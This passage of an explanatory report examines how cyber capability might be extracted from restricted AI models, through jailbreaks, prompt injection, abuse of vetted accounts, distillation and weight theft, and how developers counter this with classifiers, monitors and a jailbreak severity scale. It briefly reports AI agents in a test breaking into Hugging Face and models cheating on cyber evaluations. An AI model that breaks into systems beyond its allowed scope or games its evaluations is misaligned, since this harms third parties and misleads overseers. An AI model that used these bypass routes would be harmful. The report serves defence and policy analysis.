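# How cyber capability could be extracted from restricted AI models, and how developers try to prevent it

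## Restricted cyber models and the ways capability can escape them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's cyber capability is its ability to break into computer systems or work out how someone could. This includes finding flaws in software (vulnerabilities), writing programs that turn a flaw into a working attack (exploits), and carrying out a full intrusion, which involves getting into a network, moving between machines and reaching the attacker's target. A language model does this work as an agent, using tools its user provides, such as a command line. It acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for hours without human intervention.

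In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), judged some of their models too capable at cyber tasks to offer everyone in full. A restricted model is a model, or a configuration of one, whose strongest capabilities the developer withholds from the general public. Developers restrict models with safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or banning accounts. An adversary who cannot get the capability by asking for it may try to trick the model, take over an account, copy what the model produces or steal the model itself.

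Removing the capability would be a poor solution because defenders need it too. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and security teams often write an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, acknowledges that some defensive work requires techniques with offensive uses. People in the field call such abilities dual use. Two people can send a model the same request, one to protect a network and the other to steal from it. They differ in who they are and whether the target's owner has agreed, and a model can seldom verify either from the text it receives.

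### The evidence that led developers to restrict models

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how the model performed on capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

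A few weeks later the institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through 95 such challenges at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert level and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Other recent models scored much lower, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

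Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. To test this, the institute built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model in the April test, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts are too few to rank it against Mythos Preview.

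The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at the cap. That many tokens would be a small expense for a criminal with a valuable target, costing between $1,000 and $5,000 at the prices Anthropic later set for the successor model, Mythos 5, depending on the mix of tokens read and written.

GPT-5.5 was on sale to anybody, so some observers asked why Mythos Preview was restricted. Schneier (2026) pointed to GPT-5.5's general availability in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, and added that a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. The Decoder wondered whether Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution, or whether a shortage of computing power explained the slow release. Part of the answer is that Mythos Preview had two versions.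 Epoch AI, a research group, explained that some of the early comparisons used an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations with access received a much stronger one. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

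So the restricted model was ahead of the public one, though probably not for long. The AI Security Institute regards these abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, a developer cannot prevent them just by not teaching its models to hack, and competitors' models will gain them too. In July 2026 the institute estimated that recent open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

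OpenAI reached its own turning point in August 2026 with a model called Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that ties safeguards to levels of capability, has a top level named Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find, and build working exploits for, previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
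- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" means the makers have added protections designed to make a flaw difficult to exploit. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and on 1 September concluded that it did. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

In the most telling tests, OpenAI's experts could watch Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or direction. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, produced an exploit that escaped the browser's containment. The experts then noticed that the tested version lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted its exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control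 of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, make the rating look less clear-cut. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases during these tests. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published details of its expert tests cover only one browser and one operating system. The rating is best read as a cautious judgement based on a few striking cases. It is a sensible basis for choosing safeguards, but a weaker one for predicting how often Astra would defeat a well-protected target.

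### What the tests leave out

The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not tell how it would perform against well-defended ones. Irregular's tests of Astra offer limited evidence on this question. On a set of shorter exercises, Astra averaged 100% at simulated network attacks and 52% at evasion, so staying hidden seems harder for it than breaking in.

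High scores can also come from memorization or cheating. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of the material was in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and Astra still far outperformed its predecessor. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

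Other features of the tests lower the scores. Token caps stop models that would have got further with more tokens, and a limitation that testers record one month may be gone the next, as the industrial control simulation showed. None of these scores directly measures capability gain, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. Measuring that would require comparing attackers with and without the model.

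### How developers restrict a model

The strictest option is to keep the model inside the company, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. A model kept inside the company can still do harm. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased and has never been publicly named, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

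A developer can instead give only vetted users access to the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms. By June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

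The most open form of restriction is a general release behind safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and Anthropic's system card calls them "two configurations" of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Smaller automated systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When one detects a request related to cybersecurity, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic lifts the cyber classifiers for Glasswing partners. Both versions cost the same, so lack of permission, rather than price, keeps a would-be attacker from using Mythos 5.

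Anthropic said at the launch that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom do no security work. A professional network tester would presumably trigger the classifiers far more often.

Days into the arrangement, Anthropic suspended all access to both models to comply with a government order citing national security (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Even vetted partners lost access. The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Both models were back by 1 July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic kept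 the pairing for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which in Anthropic's own tests had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

OpenAI combined general release with vetting when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first and paying users and developers were to follow within days, while the most powerful cyber functions stayed restricted to a small group of testers.

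### What an adversary needs, and which safeguards remain

The routes to a restricted capability differ most in what the adversary must obtain first. What they obtain also determines which safeguards the developer can still rely on.

| Route | What the adversary needs | Safeguards left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting that gets past the blocks | Monitoring of accounts, review of stored traffic, bans, and any layer the jailbreak does not defeat |
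| Prompt injection | Influence over material that somebody else's agent will read | The model's refusals, classifiers, monitoring of the agent's actions, and limits on what the agent may do |
| Misuse of vetted access | An account with more permission | Monitoring, blocks on the most dangerous requests, and withdrawal of access |
| Distillation | A large supply of the model's outputs | All safeguards while the adversary collects outputs, and none of them on the copy |
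| Theft of weights | A copy of the model | Only the refusals trained into the model, which a thief can try to train away |

An adversary who uses a jailbreak is still a customer on the developer's own servers, so the developer can still monitor them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of prohibited requests. Its stated aim is to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. To that end, it stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. A jailbreak that unlocks one simple answer is much less serious than one that carries an intrusion through 32 steps.

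An attacker can use prompt injection without an account, by hiding instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent reads. Vetting customers offers little protection, because the agent's activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. Monitoring the agent's behaviour can still catch the attack. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside Astra that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is departing from its user's request, and that can pause the work. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss some cases and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The attacker can do only what the hijacked agent has permission to do, but that is a good deal more when the agent belongs to a security team with relaxed safeguards.

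OpenAI's figures suggest that this relaxed access would be valuable to an adversary. Asked to create exploits to prove that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak's more permissive ones. An adversary with a stolen vetted account, or help from a dishonest employee at an approved organisation, therefore gets most of what a jailbreak would provide without having to find one. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks their highest-risk requests, but each organisation that joins such a programme adds accounts to protect. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in its first months. An adversary without a vetted account may instead split a task across several ordinary accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI includes this in its threat model and assesses whole operations as well as single answers.

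Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is slower but gives the adversary a model to keep. Every safeguard still applies while the adversary collects outputs, and Anthropic reroutes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. Once the new model exists, the original developer cannot control it. Anthropic worries that competitors could use distillation to release models with near-frontier abilities but without suitable safeguards. The copy may well be weaker in the areas where classifiers blocked answers, but ordinary outputs still pass on general programming and reasoning skill, and the AI Security Institute attributes cyber capability to that kind of skill.

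A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model and can run it where no classifier, account check or monitor exists. Developers therefore have to prevent the theft itself, through encryption, limits on which staff and systems can reach the files, and controls on data leaving the network. OpenAI tightened its protection of Astra's weights in August, before it had released the model to anyone. For a model that never leaves the company, theft of the weights is the main route open to an outsider, because there are no customer accounts to abuse and no public service to query. Once the company admits vetted users, an adversary can also attack their accounts and agents, and a general release opens all five routes. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same weights, anyone who stole the model behind the public version would also have the restricted one.

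## What a jailbreak is and how its severity is judged

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, so whether something counts as one depends on what the developer meant to block. For example, people sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic said in an early July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards that it does not count this as a cyber jailbreak, because the company does not try to prevent such leaks and publishes the instructions itself.

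A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had used the word more strictly. When an AI researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one. The researcher had got past the model's own refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but not past the classifiers, which run separately. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The July post's broader definition also covers a prompt that gets past a classifier and obtains something harmless. This definition is easier to work with because people can argue about how serious a jailbreak is instead of whether it counts as one.

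### What Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block

Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing and spreading malware, removing stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, extending control inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models would struggle to find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
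| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, managing patches, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic concedes that even prohibited activities can have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly practise evading detection. Anthropic still prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. High-risk dual-use activities, by contrast, are the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems.

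Finding vulnerabilities appears in two rows of the table. Anthropic does not want to block it altogether, and points out that security researchers have long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, and from generating exploits automatically. Which row a flaw belongs in depends on what other widely available models can find. If a competitor releases a better model, some requests move from high risk to low risk even though Fable 5 has not changed.

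No classifier can follow such lines exactly. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and overlaps considerably with the low-risk category. This means legitimate users have more harmless requests blocked, but somebody who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually only get through requests that would have done no harm.

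### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how far beyond the safety margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request falls inside the margin or, at worst, in ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates the severity of these as low to moderate, because an attacker can do only one kind of thing with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, and that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

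*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines "universal" differently from Anthropic. It uses the term for a jailbreak that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content. CNAS would give a higher grade to a jailbreak that crosses fields than to one that unlocks every cyber task but nothing else, while Anthropic would call both universal. Whether a model has no known universal jailbreak can therefore depend on the definition used. According to Poireault, Anthropic and its partners set out to agree on a standard definition, among other things.

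Sorting jailbreaks this way also fails to separate how harmful the unblocked behaviour is from how much of it the jailbreak unblocks. For example, a technique that worked on every kind of request but only ever produced harmless answers would have no obvious place.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has long used a common 0-to-10 scale for flaws in programs, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic drafted a similar scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), so that developers and governments could discuss a finding in the same terms. The draft has four axes.

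| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools, including weaker models, can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
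| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

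Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can be very hard to reproduce and still be valuable to an expert hacker who manages it. Capability gain also depends on reliability. If a technique produces many answers but only a few work, the gain is lower when the attacker still needs expertise to pick those out.

An assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while obtaining a harmless example of a common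 database attack, of the sort found in tutorials, is CJS-0.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the computed level is a minimum, which an assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to require a response on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other unrepaired ones.

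Simply adding up points can understate a jailbreak's severity. A technique that helps experts a great deal but is narrow, laborious and secret earns nearly all its points on one axis, so its total may be no higher than that of a mildly useful trick that everybody knows. Because the total sets only a minimum severity level, an assessor can raise the level to correct for this, but a developer cannot argue it down afterwards.

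Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw, the jailbreak's severity depends on whether other available tools could find it too. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The jailbreak would rate as more severe in December 2021 if no other tool or model could find the flaw, because it would give an attacker something unobtainable elsewhere. An assessor might then raise the level further, since Anthropic's grounds for doing so include the discovery of a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software.

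Anthropic plans to match its response to the jailbreak's severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying provisional countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

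### The dispute of June 2026

The draft came out of a dispute that had just led to Anthropic's two best models being taken off the market. Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that the model was coming and had met no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

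On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order by saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted one. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision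 "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department. S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing contains no technical findings from any evaluation.

There is little evidence for the claim that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected this, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

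Amazon has said almost nothing in public. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions. It is unclear whether Amazon thought the finding justified withdrawing the model. It is also unclear who started the testing, though one of Politico's sources, whom Nolan cites, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5.

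Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the order, calls the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

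Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and the letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos suggested that the White House had been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help.

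The signatories went further than Anthropic, writing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model, and says only that Fable 5, with its safeguards, offers attackers nothing unique.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides were judging different things. Anthropic and its defenders looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have been more concerned with the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5 is alarming, whatever it has exposed so far. The legal grounds are consistent with this view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced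 AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither power requires officials to show that a jailbreak is severe. The law firm also notes that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and that one of Anthropic's customers had challenged the order in court.

### Grading the Amazon finding

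After the shutdown, Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. On the CJS scale, the capability gain would therefore be zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0. Scoring would stop there, so the technique's ease of use would not affect the rating.

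The comparison is strong evidence that an attacker gained nothing from the particular flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock. Testing that would require trying the technique on flaws that weaker models miss, and Anthropic's published comparison does not include such a test. The fact that the flaws were already known does not settle the question either, since testers routinely use known flaws to measure what a model can do with unknown ones. Stamos offered some reassurance, saying that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. The finding was most likely minor, but the public evidence does not prove it.

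The exploit demonstration is also hard to place in Anthropic's categories. Anthropic called it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, which would place it inside the safety margin. Yet its own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, and it says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Judged by category, one of Fable 5's answers looks like something the safeguards should have stopped, and the jailbreak looks narrow and harmful. Judged by capability gain, the jailbreak is not severe at all, because a much weaker model could write the same code. Both descriptions can be true, so Anthropic was not simply mistaken when it said that attackers had gained nothing, and neither were the officials who heard that the safeguards had failed to block an exploit.

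Anthropic still repaired the bypass, with the classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris had predicted that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks wrong if fixing the problem means stopping the reported technique. The second was partly right, since Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

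False positives also occurred outside coding. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that when its writer asked the restored Fable 5 about jailbreak research, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 usually handles blocked requests, and Anthropic had just shown that it could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Unless the technique would have achieved more on harder material, the new block probably kept little from attackers and did more to end the dispute.

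The Commerce Department partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, allowing selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and withdrew them on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

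Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the order seems odd, because Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments to CAISI, and CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the department acted.

### Objections to the scale

Because capability gain depends on what else is available, a jailbreak's severity can fall without anyone becoming safer. Each time a developer releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model of similar ability score lower. This is the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawal takes nothing from attackers who can get the same help elsewhere, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of the total danger from AI. Ratings also go out of date quickly. Open models are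 only months behind closed ones, so a capability gain that is unique today may count for nothing within a year. A CJS level therefore needs a date beside it. The Log4Shell example and the rule against lowering a score are consistent only if the rule applies within a single assessment and a later assessment can score the jailbreak afresh.

Several minor findings could also add up to something serious, for example if an attacker found a different small jailbreak for each step of an intrusion. Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the level when findings combine, but the assessor has to know about all of them, and researchers may have reported them separately and in confidence. And if scoring does stop at zero gain, a plain reading of the rule would leave a set of CJS-0 findings at CJS-0, even if together they let a novice do an expert's work. CNAS proposes a "depth" axis that would help,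 which measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work on a task. Extended work matters most for cyber capability, and Anthropic's draft covers it only indirectly, by noting that a broad technique is more likely to work on every step of an attack.

Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS scores describe how bad a software flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. Organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first, with poor results, and the American government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. Resilient Cyber wants a jailbreak scale to avoid this problem by considering what the model can access, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The model's existing access matters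 less when attackers jailbreak it from their own accounts, because they then supply the tools and the target.

The hardest objection is that developers score jailbreaks of their own models. By its own comparison, Anthropic would have given CJS-0 to the finding that led to the shutdown of its best models. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because the decisive judgement comes earlier, when somebody chooses which tools to compare the jailbreak with and decides whether the gain is zero. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave, tests models for many leading developers before release. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and give no guarantee of acting.

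CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and grade them. In June, such a process might have provided the missing test of how far Amazon's technique could go. But government assessors would have their own credibility problem. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use safety measures as leverage over companies they regard as uncooperative. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's writer helped found that project and admits to being biased.

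Developers have so far led the work on severity scales. Anthropic brought Amazon, Microsoft and Google into the drafting, so the company that raised the alarm in June now helps write the scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A common industry scale would make it harder for one company to choose a scale that flatters it, but developers would still be writing the standard for their own models.

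## Refusals, classifiers and other safeguards that block requests

A user might give a restricted model the source code of a web server, which the user may or may not run, and ask it to find a flaw and write a working exploit. The model may decline, or a separate system may flag the request or flag the answer while the model is still writing it. The user then gets a refusal or, with some models, an answer from a weaker model.

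### What a model learns to refuse

A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including a request for an exploit. Its developer then trains it further, rewarding it for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones that look similar. Without the harmless examples, the model could learn to refuse any request that mentions an exploit, including those from people trying to repair software.

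An agent can do harm through the commands it runs, so it also has to learn which actions to avoid. OpenAI therefore trained Astra in simulated working environments as well as on conversations, and built some of those environments from records of real cyber-related use. It also trained Astra against jailbreak attempts, so that the model would still refuse disguised harmful requests.

Astra has two refusal settings. It helps with many dual-use tasks on the ordinary setting but refuses most of them on the stricter one, which OpenAI switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk. This partly solves the problem of the web server request, because OpenAI can use what it knows about the account when the user's intent is unclear from the text.

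The public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, share the same weights and therefore the same trained refusals, so the difference between them lies almost entirely in the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests of the next version, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, even though it is the version for vetted users.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

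Anthropic uses the classifiers to detect both requests for harmful cyber tasks and harmful material in the model's output. Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, Anthropic can change them without retraining it. The new classifier developed in response to Amazon's report was ready 18 days after the government's order.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage screening system. First, a small classifier called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes traffic related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, which is itself a language model. The system then combines the results of both classifiers to decide whether to block the conversation.

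This arrangement saves a great deal of computing. The main model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, whereas running a second language model on every conversation would take a lot. Most people who use Fable are not asking about cybersecurity, so their conversations need only the probe. The web server request would go on to the second stage, which can examine it more closely and clear it if the probe flagged it by mistake.

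The design builds on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic had a language model generate examples from the list and trained the classifiers on them, so it could respond to a new threat by revising the list and generating new examples. The original system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Its successor added the low-compute first stage.

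For the cyber version, Anthropic began with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules. It added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most and then, over several rounds, attacks that its own automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible. That choice fits the evidence on capability, since a 32-step intrusion looks very different from a single question about a flaw.

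The classifiers are good at detecting ordinary offensive cyber work when nobody is trying to evade them. When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Fable 5 with blocked requests refused, the model made no progress on any of the tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in a test set drawn from the categories that Anthropic means to block. Neither test measured the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks.

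### What the user gets after a block

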